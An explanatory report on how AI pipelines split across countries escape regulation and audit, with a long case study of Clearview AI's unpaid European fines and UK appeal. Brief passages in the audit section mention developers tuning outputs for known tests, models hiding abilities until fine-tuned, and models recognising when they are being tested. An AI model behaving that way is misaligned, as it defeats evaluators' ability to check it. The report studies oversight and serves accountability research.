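# Splitting an AI pipeline across countries to avoid regulation

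## What are the stages of an AI pipeline, and what gives a regulator power over each?

An AI pipeline is the sequence of work that turns raw data into a service people use. It has four stages: data collection, training, inference hosting (running the trained model on servers) and deployment (offering it to users). The stages often take place in different countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on AI risks, notes that systems developed in one country are often used in others, and that harm may occur in a country that neither built nor trained the system.

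With few exceptions, a regulator's inspectors can enter a building, copy a hard drive or freeze a bank account only in their own country. A company that splits its pipeline across four countries may therefore face four regulators, each with power over only part of the work. Whether the company escapes regulation depends on what is physically located in each country and which facts are enough to bring the company under that country's law.

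### What passes from one stage to the next

Data collection produces a dataset of photographs, text, recordings or medical records, often labelled by hand. Datasets are files, so they are easy to send abroad over a network, and companies have long sent this kind of work to other countries. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) traces the networks of firms that supply parts of AI systems back several decades, to the outsourcing of data labelling. But sending data abroad can still be unlawful. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million over weak safeguards for European drivers' data sent to the United States, a case Aryan Sharma discusses in *When AI Rules Diverge* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026).

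In training, a program works through the dataset and adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the data better. Once training ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and laws on the most advanced ("frontier") models commonly apply when training uses more than a set number of them.

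Training has the largest physical footprint of any stage. Its arithmetic needs large numbers of specialised chips, the one input that must travel by ship, lorry or aircraft. The chips pass through customs and then sit in a building that uses a great deal of power. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, access to electricity increasingly limits the supply of computing power, and new American data centres struggle to get grid connections.

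The person using the chips can be anywhere, though, because remote access lets them use chips in a distant data centre over a network without possessing them. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026), which runs American export controls on commercial technology, announced a rule on remote access. Customers subject to restrictions on buying chips were able to use them through data centres in third countries, and some Chinese companies trained models this way on American chips they could not import. The chips are shipped across one border, the customer's data and instructions then cross another over the network, and the finished weights come back the same way.

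Weights are easy to move. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes under twenty minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes moving models across jurisdictions as trivial, even where the legality of training or deploying them differs. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download and run it, so the developer doesn't need to arrange the transfer. The United States tried to control exports of weights. In January 2025, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), placed a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Four months later the agency said it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it deleted the export classification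 for weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. It also needs chips, but large cloud providers already have them installed in many countries, and customers can choose among those locations. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI platforms can already enforce at this stage, lists the options: Amazon's Bedrock service sets model access region by region, Google's Vertex AI has separate quotas for each region, OpenAI lets eligible accounts choose a region for a project, and Anthropic's interface has a location parameter with the values "us" and "global". Vendors built these controls largely so that customers could keep data inside a jurisdiction and prove it. The controls also let customers choose where inference is hosted by changing a setting, at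 least within the regions a vendor offers.

Deployment is the last stage. Its outputs, such as a match, a score, or a paragraph of text, cross the border as ordinary internet traffic. The users and the people the outputs affect mostly stay where they are, which is why much recent law bases jurisdiction on their location.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish between two state powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make its law apply to someone's conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is its power to compel compliance or punish a breach, through courts, police or administrators. Ryngaert (2015) explains in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law* that the rules on enforcing are far stricter than the rules on prescribing.

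Both sets of rules go back to the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927 by its president's casting vote. A French and a Turkish vessel had collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and France objected when Turkey put a French national on trial. The judgment left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but forbade them to exercise power on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom allows it.

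States' freedom to apply their laws to events abroad has since narrowed. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, reads later practice as requiring a "sufficient connection" between the state and the event. Enforcing a law on foreign soil without the host state's consent remains, in Kamminga's words, "absolutely unlawful".

A state can therefore easily have the power to make a law without the power to enforce it. Parliament can sit in its own capital and pass a law about face databases abroad, but officials have to go to the other country to search the office that holds the database. Ryngaert writes that the state can then act only within its own territory, by arresting a person who comes to the country or seizing property the defendant keeps there. A company with neither staff nor property in the country can leave a fine unpaid unless another state helps to collect it. The American face-recognition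 company Clearview AI has become the standard test case for this problem.

Help from other states is uncertain. Some have passed "blocking statutes", which forbid their companies to comply with a foreign law they consider overreaching. Kamminga cites a British act of 1980 and an EU regulation of 1996, both aimed at American measures. Even when a state has exported goods to trace, the host country's law can limit its checks. Under BIS regulations, American officials who check on exported items abroad are to act consistently with local law as far as possible.

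The law is unsettled on whether an investigator can search a server abroad from their own country. Nobody objects if the information is public, or if the host state or the holder of the data consents. Ryngaert finds that some states also conduct these searches when none of those conditions is met. Belgian law, for example, lets an investigating judge order the copying of data held abroad as long as the other state is told, which Ryngaert thinks is hard to reconcile with *Lotus*. A regulator who wants inference logs from a foreign data centre faces the same legal uncertainty unless the company hands them over.

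### Five connecting factors

The fact that brings an activity under a law is its connecting factor. Five of them do most of the work in the laws that bear on AI:

- Place of the act. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention of 2001, as Ryngaert notes, requires each party to establish jurisdiction over offences committed in its territory.
- Establishment of the company. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, even if the processing itself happens elsewhere.
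- Location of the people affected, or of the market. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act covers foreign providers who place a system on the EU market, and also those whose system's output is used in the EU.
- Origin of the hardware. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, American export rules cover "all U.S. origin items wherever located".
- Headquarters or ownership. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any entity whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, China among them, wherever the entity itself is.

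Establishment and headquarters tests are similar but cover different companies. A branch office can count as an establishment, so a foreign firm can acquire one by opening a branch in the regulator's country. A headquarters test depends on where the company at the top of the ownership chain is based, so adding a subsidiary in a third country doesn't change the result.

The factors also differ in how hard they are to shift. The place of the act is the weakest basis for regulating any stage that consists of moving files, because the company can soon perform the act somewhere else. Users are much harder to replace. A chip's origin is fixed at the factory, and BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extend American control to items made abroad if the items, or the plant that made them, are the direct product of specified American technology or software. This reach matters because hardware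 is the part of the pipeline that cannot be sent as a file.

The market factor also leaves a gap, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act generally doesn't apply to a company that trains abroad and never sells in the EU, if nobody there uses its outputs.

A pipeline split across four countries is more likely to fall under several countries' laws at once than under none. Ryngaert lists the grounds on which a state can claim an internet activity as its own: the server is there, someone uploads or views the content there, the content is aimed at people there, or the effects occur there. International law has no rule that ranks these claims, so several can stand at once. But the countries that want to enforce their laws may lack the power to do so.

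### Faces from A, a service in D

A hypothetical company sells face recognition. A contractor photographs people in the streets of country A and sends the pictures to the company's head office in B, where the company trains its model. It rents servers in C to run the model and sells subscriptions over the internet to shops in D, where it has no office or bank account. The chips in B and C come from a fifth country with export rules like the American ones. In this example, each country's law is about as broad as the real ones above.

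| Country | What its law catches, and by which factor | What its regulator can inspect or seize |
|---|---|---|
| A | Data collection, by place of the act; possibly training too, because the people photographed are in A | The contractor's cameras and records, and any copy of the pictures left in A |
| B | Training, by place of the act; possibly all four stages, by establishment or headquarters | Offices, staff, training records, chips, bank accounts, the original weights |
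| C | Inference hosting, by place of the act | The rented servers, request logs, one copy of the weights |
| D | Deployment, by location of the market; possibly hosting too, because shops in D use the outputs | The service's answers to test queries, the shops' records, payments not yet sent |
| Chips' country of origin | Use of the chips for training and hosting, by origin of the hardware | The exporter's records at home; nothing in B or C without their consent |

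B's regulator has by far the most access to the company. If B also has the weakest privacy law of the five countries, its regulator can charge the company with little, while regulators in A and D, where residents bear the harm, can see only the first and last stages of the pipeline. This arrangement is what worries people about split pipelines, and it depends much more on where the head office and training records are than on the number of countries.

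Seizure also affects weights and chips differently. If C confiscates the servers, its regulator gets a copy of the weights, but the company can load another copy in a different region. Confiscating the chips does more damage because chips can't be copied, but the chips in C probably belong to a cloud provider that has done nothing wrong.

D would have more power if the company opened a sales office there, because D could then act against an establishment, some staff and perhaps a bank account. If D were a large market, the threat of exclusion might be enough to make the company produce its training records voluntarily. A small D has no such leverage. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which studies AI assessment in the Global South, describes how a country that hosts none of the computing power, holds none of the documents and makes up little of the provider's market may have nobody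 it can effectively hold to account.

### Cost, arbitrage and breaking the law

The company in the example may have chosen those countries for reasons other than avoiding regulation. B may have cheap electricity or a data centre with spare chips. C may be close to the customers in D, which shortens the wait for an answer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have their headquarters in the United States and data centres in many jurisdictions. A customer of either can end up with a pipeline in several countries without having thought about regulation.

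Regulatory arbitrage is choosing where or how to do something in order to face lighter rules. It is usually legal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more narrowly, to mean firms relocating to avoid stricter rules, but a company can also keep its head office where it is and move a single stage of its AI pipeline to another country.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses a related idea, "avoision", for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It counts a strategy as avoision of the AI Act if the strategy complies with the letter of the law, goes against its purpose and makes economic sense. An older example in the paper is Chrysler, which imported vehicles as passenger cars to get a tax break, then removed the rear seats so that the vehicles counted as light trucks under easier environmental rules.

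The incentive in the AI Act is similar. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm facing both has reason to follow the Act's wording while avoiding its intent. Their catalogue is largely hypothetical, though. They say that little avoision of the Act had come to light when they wrote, and they rely on precedents from other fields.

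Breaking the law is different from regulatory arbitrage. An exporter who ships chips without a required licence, or a customer who conceals its Chinese parent company to get them, has committed a violation however many countries the pipeline touches. Arbitrage is hard to distinguish from cost-saving in practice, because either can lead a company to split its pipeline across the same countries, and a company can have both motives. Proving which one weighed more would take internal documents or a suspiciously timed move. None of the five connecting factors requires a regulator to prove motive, which is a considerable legal advantage.

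### The comparison with tax havens

*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023), a June article for the legal and security site Lawfare, predicted a chain of "jurisdictional arbitrage" in AI, modelled on the shell companies that hide money. In its hypothetical example, a holding company in Bermuda uses a Brazilian data centre to run an algorithm licensed from Ireland on data from a country with weak privacy law, and the profits go to Guernsey. In March 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala made a similar case in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, comparing AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to escape the king's tax.

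Both are arguments by analogy, and neither includes an example of a company that has split its pipeline to escape a rule. Nussbaum also conceded that the most effective systems of 2023 were large, expensive and controlled by firms with much to lose, but expected the problem to grow as models became smaller and cheaper to run.

Nussbaum's best comparison is with merchant ships, which owners register in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter safety and labour rules. If owners can do this with ships, which are large and easy to track, Nussbaum reasons that software should be even harder to regulate. But Ryngaert describes a partial remedy in the law of the sea. A state can exercise jurisdiction over a foreign ship that enters its port, on matters such as pollution or working conditions. A ship has to dock to unload, whereas the company in the example can serve every shop in D without bringing any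 property into the country.

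## Why is a pipeline spread over several countries hard to audit?

An audit is an examination of an AI system, its data or its developer by someone entitled to check compliance. Suppose the regulator in country D, where shops subscribe to the face-recognition service, hears complaints that the company trained its model on people's photographs without their consent. The regulator can quickly buy a subscription and test the service, but it needs records kept in countries A and B to find out where the photographs came from.

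### What an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, January 2024) sorts audits by the access the auditor is given. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and reads the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal calculations, and train the model further (fine-tuning). Grey-box access is between the two. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

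As far as the public knew at the time, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied on black-box access and a little documentation. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a transparency scorecard for GPT-4, records that OpenAI's own report on the model gave no details of its hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

A full audit of the face-recognition company would draw on six kinds of evidence:

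| Evidence | What an auditor can learn from it | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and records of its origin | Whether the company had permission to use the photographs | Originals with the contractor in A, the assembled dataset in B |
| Training logs | Which data went into which version of the model | B |
| Compute records | How much arithmetic the training took, and whether it passed a legal threshold | B |
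| Weights | What the model can do, including abilities that ordinary use doesn't bring out | The original in B, a copy in C |
| Internal test results | What the company knew about errors before it sold the service | B |
| Staff who can answer questions | Why the company made the choices it did | Mostly B, some in A |

D doesn't appear in the last column at all.

### What testing from outside can establish

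D's regulator can still learn useful things by testing the service. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box testing, though the title *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* can be misread as dismissing it. Such testing shows how the system behaves in practice, is easy to repeat, and doesn't require the auditor to understand the model's inner workings. D's regulator could submit pictures of a thousand volunteers and measure how often the service names the wrong person, by age or skin colour. It needs nobody's permission in B, though the company could close its account.

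Testing a system only through queries can prove that a fault exists, but not that there are none. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries gives a guarantee without further assumptions. A developer who knows which tests are coming can also adjust the outputs for those cases and leave the flaw in place. An outsider also can't tell whether a good answer comes from the model or from a filter in front of it.

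White-box access helps with some of this. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor with black-box access can only look for pandering in the answers the model gives to conservatives and liberals. An auditor with white-box access can also test whether a classifier can distinguish the two groups using the model's internal representations. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune the model, which can bring out harmful abilities that the developer had trained it to hide. Casper and colleagues acknowledged, however, that thoroughly analyzing a large model's internals was still an unsolved problem.

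Even the model's weights wouldn't be enough to investigate the complaint in D. An auditor can use them to learn what the model does with a face, but not whether the person agreed to be photographed. For that, the auditor needs the dataset and the paperwork behind it. Casper and colleagues cite two audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training datasets. Earlier checks had missed this material, and the auditors could find it only because they had the data. If C's regulator seized the servers, it could test the model in depth but couldn't trace any of the photographs used to train it.

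*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that examining only the final version of a model comes too late. Some of the most severe risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally, often long before release. Apollo's example is a 2026 incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which it says arose far too early in development for final testing to catch. Many of these risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In a split pipeline, development and internal use take place in B before D's regulator has anything to test.

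### How the audit fails

The regulator in D can't search the head office in B, so it has to write and ask for the records. The company can cooperate, ignore the letter or deny that D's law applies to it, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with Italy's data protection authority. B's regulator could search the office, but may have no grounds if the training was lawful in B.

Even if the face-recognition company cooperates, some of the evidence belongs to other companies. The contractor in A has the consent forms, if there are any, and the cloud provider in C may hold server logs that the face-recognition company never sees. Neither sells anything in D, and D's regulator may not know their names. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to chart who supplies whom in AI. It starts from 36 model developers and uses over 13,000 public documents from November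 2022 to October 2026 to identify about 9,700 organisations. The paper describes the map as incomplete because public documents omit private deals. The map is also densest around the large developers, so a street-photography contract with a small firm in A is the sort of link it would miss.

The regulator can compel the shops to answer, but the shops know very little. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call the limit of what a firm can see along its supply chain the "accountability horizon". They discuss cross-border chains and regulatory arbitrage as related difficulties. *Position is Power* (2025) finds the same limit in system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's question. Each firm in the chain can add instructions that change how the model behaves, but it sees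 only the ones it wrote.

A better-informed shop might not help much. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user of a system often can't answer for its risks. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may be unaware of a risk it has created. Or the risk may come from the way several firms' technologies interact, and appear only once the system is in use. The paper proposes holding each firm responsible according to its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without excusing the user. This seems a fair way to share blame, but regulators still have to enforce it across borders. D's regulator could assign most of the responsibility to firms in A and B and find that it can fine only the shops.

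The law may also forbid a willing company to hand over records. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual assistance treaty, although the company may have other lawful grounds for the transfer. China's Data Security Law of 2021 goes further and bars organisations in China from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An unwilling company can cite such laws as an excuse, and a foreign regulator will struggle to tell whether they really prevent disclosure.

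Trade secrets are easier to deal with. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely on the developer's servers, so the weights never leave, or having them work in a secure room at the developer's offices. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Those inspectors can cross borders because the host states have agreed to admit them. Country D's regulator has no comparable treaty right to enter an office in country B.

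An audit can fail even when every regulator gets the information it asks for. Country A's regulator finds a contractor taking pictures in public streets, which A may allow. B's finds a company training a model on a dataset it paid for. C's finds a customer renting servers, and D's finds shops using a security product. Each can close its file without finding a breach. The case against the company may depend on both how it obtained the faces and what the shops do with the results, but no regulator has looked at the two together. Regulators can pool their files in a joint investigation if their laws let them share the information.

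### Getting evidence from abroad

States traditionally obtain evidence from abroad through mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to gather it under a treaty. D's justice ministry would send a request to its counterpart in B. Officials there would check it against B's own law, then obtain a court order or send the police. D can request documents, searches and witness statements, so in principle it could obtain nearly everything in the table above this way. But the process is slow. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

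Records that arrive after ten months may describe a model the company has already replaced. The risk can also change in that time. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the AI agents used inside four companies and expected the risk to increase substantially "in the coming months". Mutual legal assistance is also mainly for criminal cases, so a data protection authority pursuing an administrative fine usually can't use it.

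The American CLOUD Act of 2018 is faster but narrower. It requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid warrant or similar order, even if the data is stored abroad. If the provider in C were American, a prosecutor in the United States could obtain files stored there without going through C's government. D's regulator couldn't, because the Act lets other governments send orders straight to American providers only for serious crime, and only after making an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have done. The Act also covers only stored data, so it gives nobody the right to question an engineer or inspect a training run.

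The EU's 2023 e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from August 2026, similarly lets a prosecutor in one member state order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. It too is for criminal proceedings. These fast routes were therefore designed for prosecutors, while the bodies most likely to audit an AI system are civil regulators.

A civil regulator may do better if the law requires developers to document how they built and tested a system and to keep the file ready for inspection, often through a representative in the regulator's own country. The EU's AI Act contains such duties. They avoid the wait because the file should already exist when the regulator asks for it. The weakness is that the developer writes the file. D's regulator could read that the photographs came from consenting adults, but it would have to go back to A to check that statement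 against the contractor's forms.

### Evaluators inside the company

A company can also give outsiders access by contract, which makes borders matter much less. An evaluator with a company laptop can open a training log stored in any country, subject to the export and secrecy laws that bind the company. In the example, an evaluator at the head office in B could see most of the evidence in the table. The contractor in A and the cloud provider in C would have to agree separately to open their records, since the evaluator's contract with the developer doesn't bind them.

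Anthropic and OpenAI both made arrangements like this in autumn 2026. In its account of external testing, OpenAI says it had already let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In METR's exercise early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning and other non-public information. The companies couldn't veto the joint report, but until a company approved the release of its information, it could drop out without the public learning of it. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor central to its assessment.

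The October arrangement went further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, who quotes the terms, reports that the team's six members get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

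Redactions can still remove a great deal. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping rival developers. For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories in the October terms. A regulator in D who read the published version would learn METR's conclusions but couldn't check much of the evidence behind them.

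OpenAI's terms are tighter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit, describes its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for further access. It can also ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

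Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. This restriction on publishing what employees say weakens one of the main advantages of working on site, which is that staff can explain what the documents leave out.

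Critics disagree about how useful the arrangements are. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them. Gyges (2026) is much harsher, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic published its terms a month later, and their ban on vetoes answers part of this criticism, but the point about authority still holds. Both companies' arrangements are voluntary, and a company that had split its pipeline to avoid scrutiny would have little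 reason to offer one.

Company evaluators sometimes get results without legal powers. After reviewing a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version in line with changes they had discussed. But METR can't fine a company or order it to stop selling a service, and its contract gives D's regulator no right to see the evidence.

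Financial auditing offers a precedent for compelling access across a border. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but for more than a decade it couldn't fully inspect those based in mainland China and Hong Kong. In December 2020 the United States passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would end American trading in a company's shares if the board couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and that December the board reported that it had complete access for the first time.

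## Can a data protection authority collect a fine from a company with no assets in its territory?

A data protection authority has leverage over a company that wants customers in its territory, because the company could lose that market. The same threat opened Chinese audit firms to American inspectors. The authority has much less leverage over a company that copies people's photographs from the internet and has no office, customers or bank account where those people live. Clearview AI is in roughly that position in Europe. Five European authorities have fined it since 2022, and there is no report that it has paid any of the fines.

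### When the GDPR applies to a foreign company

Article 3 of the GDPR covers a company in three situations:

- It processes personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU.
- It has no EU establishment but offers goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they pay.
- It has no EU establishment but monitors people's behaviour, as far as that behaviour takes place in the EU.

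The second and third situations depend on where people are, whatever their nationality. A website doesn't count as an offer of services just because people in the EU can open it. Under the regulation's preamble, the test is whether there are signs that the company intends to serve them, such as prices in euros. Monitoring is vaguer. The preamble's example is tracking people online, including to build profiles that predict their preferences or behaviour. The UK kept nearly the same wording in the UK GDPR after it left the EU.

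A foreign company with its main European office in an EU country usually deals with that country's authority as its lead regulator. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead regulator, so every national authority can open its own case. This is why several national authorities have fined Clearview separately.

### Clearview and its fines

Clearview is a Delaware corporation headquartered in New York. *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a decision of an American federal appeals court, describes how Clearview's search engine works. Software copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and turns each face into a "facial vector", a set of numbers describing its geometry. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back the other pictures of that person in the database, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's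 name, friends, religion or politics.

The company claims to have collected more than 60 billion photographs, according to noyb, a privacy group in Vienna that has filed several complaints against it. Its customers once included private companies, but Hamilton writes that it has served only American federal and state agencies and their contractors since a 2022 settlement, if not earlier.

Clearview's pipeline is hardly split across countries. The people in the photographs live all over the world, but the company, its database and its customers are in the United States. A data protection authority can have difficulty collecting a fine even when only one border separates it from the company.

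The earliest European order was a small one. Matthias Marx, a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, found a biometric profile of his own face in Clearview's system and complained to the data protection authority in Hamburg. The authority told Clearview in 2021 to delete the profile, and Biometric Update's *Delete one person's biometric records, German Data Protection Authority orders Clearview AI* reported, citing noyb, that the company would do so. Larger cases followed, most of them ending in fines:

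| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not obeying the first decision | April 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines from EU countries add up to €95.7 million. *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová's overview for the Czech site Lupa.cz, also lists the British fine and puts the total at €107 million. Austria found a breach too but didn't fine Clearview. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) records that Austria ordered the company to erase the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative.

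In April 2025 the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia reported that Clearview had paid nothing and apparently hadn't deleted the European data. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) quotes Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, as saying of the Dutch fine that the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. Mulcaire thus addressed the first two parts of Article 3 but denied the third, monitoring, without giving a reason.

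Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, argued that the company couldn't delete French residents' data because a photograph doesn't show whether someone has French citizenship. Article 3 of the GDPR depends on where people are, not on their citizenship, but a photograph often doesn't show where someone is either.

Clearview still seems not to have paid the fines. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* described them as unpaid in October 2025, and Vlačihová's later overview comes to the same conclusion. The British fine is a separate matter because Clearview has challenged it in court.

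### The British appeal

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview in May 2022 and ordered it to stop processing UK residents' data. Clearview appealed, partly on the ground that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and the First-tier Tribunal accepted that argument in October 2023. The tribunal distinguished the law's territorial scope, which concerns where the people and the company are, from its material scope, which concerns the kinds of activity it covers.

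The tribunal rejected Clearview's argument on territorial scope, holding that the company's clients were monitoring people's behaviour and that its own processing was "related to" that monitoring. But Clearview won on material scope because its clients were foreign governments. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the tribunal reasoned that neither version of the GDPR applies to the activities of foreign governments, and it treated Clearview's work for them the same way. If that ruling had stood, a company could have escaped the ICO's jurisdiction by selling only to police forces abroad.

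The Upper Tribunal reversed the ruling in a decision dated 6 October 2025. It held that Clearview's processing was separate from its clients' and fell outside the exclusion for foreign governments. It also went further than the earlier ruling on territorial scope, finding that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. Clearview had argued that monitoring requires active watching or analysis. The tribunal preferred a comparison from the ICO's barrister, recounted by Slaughter and May, that a camera recording a hotel lobby monitors it even if nobody is watching the screen, because someone can consult the footage when they need it. As a fallback, the tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing was related to its clients' monitoring.

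Slaughter and May think that scraping British or European people's data from the web to train AI unlike Clearview's may well count as monitoring too. But the tribunal treated the purpose of the activity as important, and Clearview collects faces so that its clients can look people up. A developer who scrapes text to train a language model has a different purpose, and could argue that the comparison with the camera doesn't apply.

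The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds, relying on a filing by Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case:

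- whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK;
- whether its processing is related to monitoring by its clients;
- whether the processing is exempt because it is part of a service to foreign states.

Privacy International argues that the appeal must fail if Clearview loses on the first ground, since the company doesn't claim a state's immunity for its own activities. Clearview maintains that it doesn't monitor anyone. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business. No judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

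If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which will have to decide whether the company broke the law. More than four years after the fine, no British tribunal has ruled on that. Even if the ICO wins completely, it will still have to collect £7.5 million from a company in New York.

### Why a court in New York won't collect

When a fined company has money in the country, collection is routine. The authority serves its decision on the company, the deadline for payment or appeal passes, and a tax office or bailiff takes the money from the company's account. In Clearview's case, Greece had trouble even serving the decision. Solomon reports that the Greek authority sent it through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address. According to a consular document of September 2024, nobody from the company came to receive it. Italy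 also went through its New York consulate but got no reply, and its state lawyers advised hiring an American law firm.

The Greek data protection authority told Solomon that it couldn't register Clearview's fine for collection, because the company has no economic activity in Europe. Under the GDPR, Clearview should have appointed an EU representative to receive documents such as the fine decision, but it never did. Even if Greece had served the decision, its revenue authority would have had no Greek account to take the money from.

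Greece could in theory ask an American court to collect, but American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." New York's statute on foreign judgments follows this rule and excludes foreign taxes, fines and other penalties. A Greek supplier who won a contract case against Clearview in Athens, by contrast, could ask a New York court to recognise the judgment and then seize the company's property. The American refusal to enforce foreign penalties is not unusual, as English courts apply much the same rule to foreign states.

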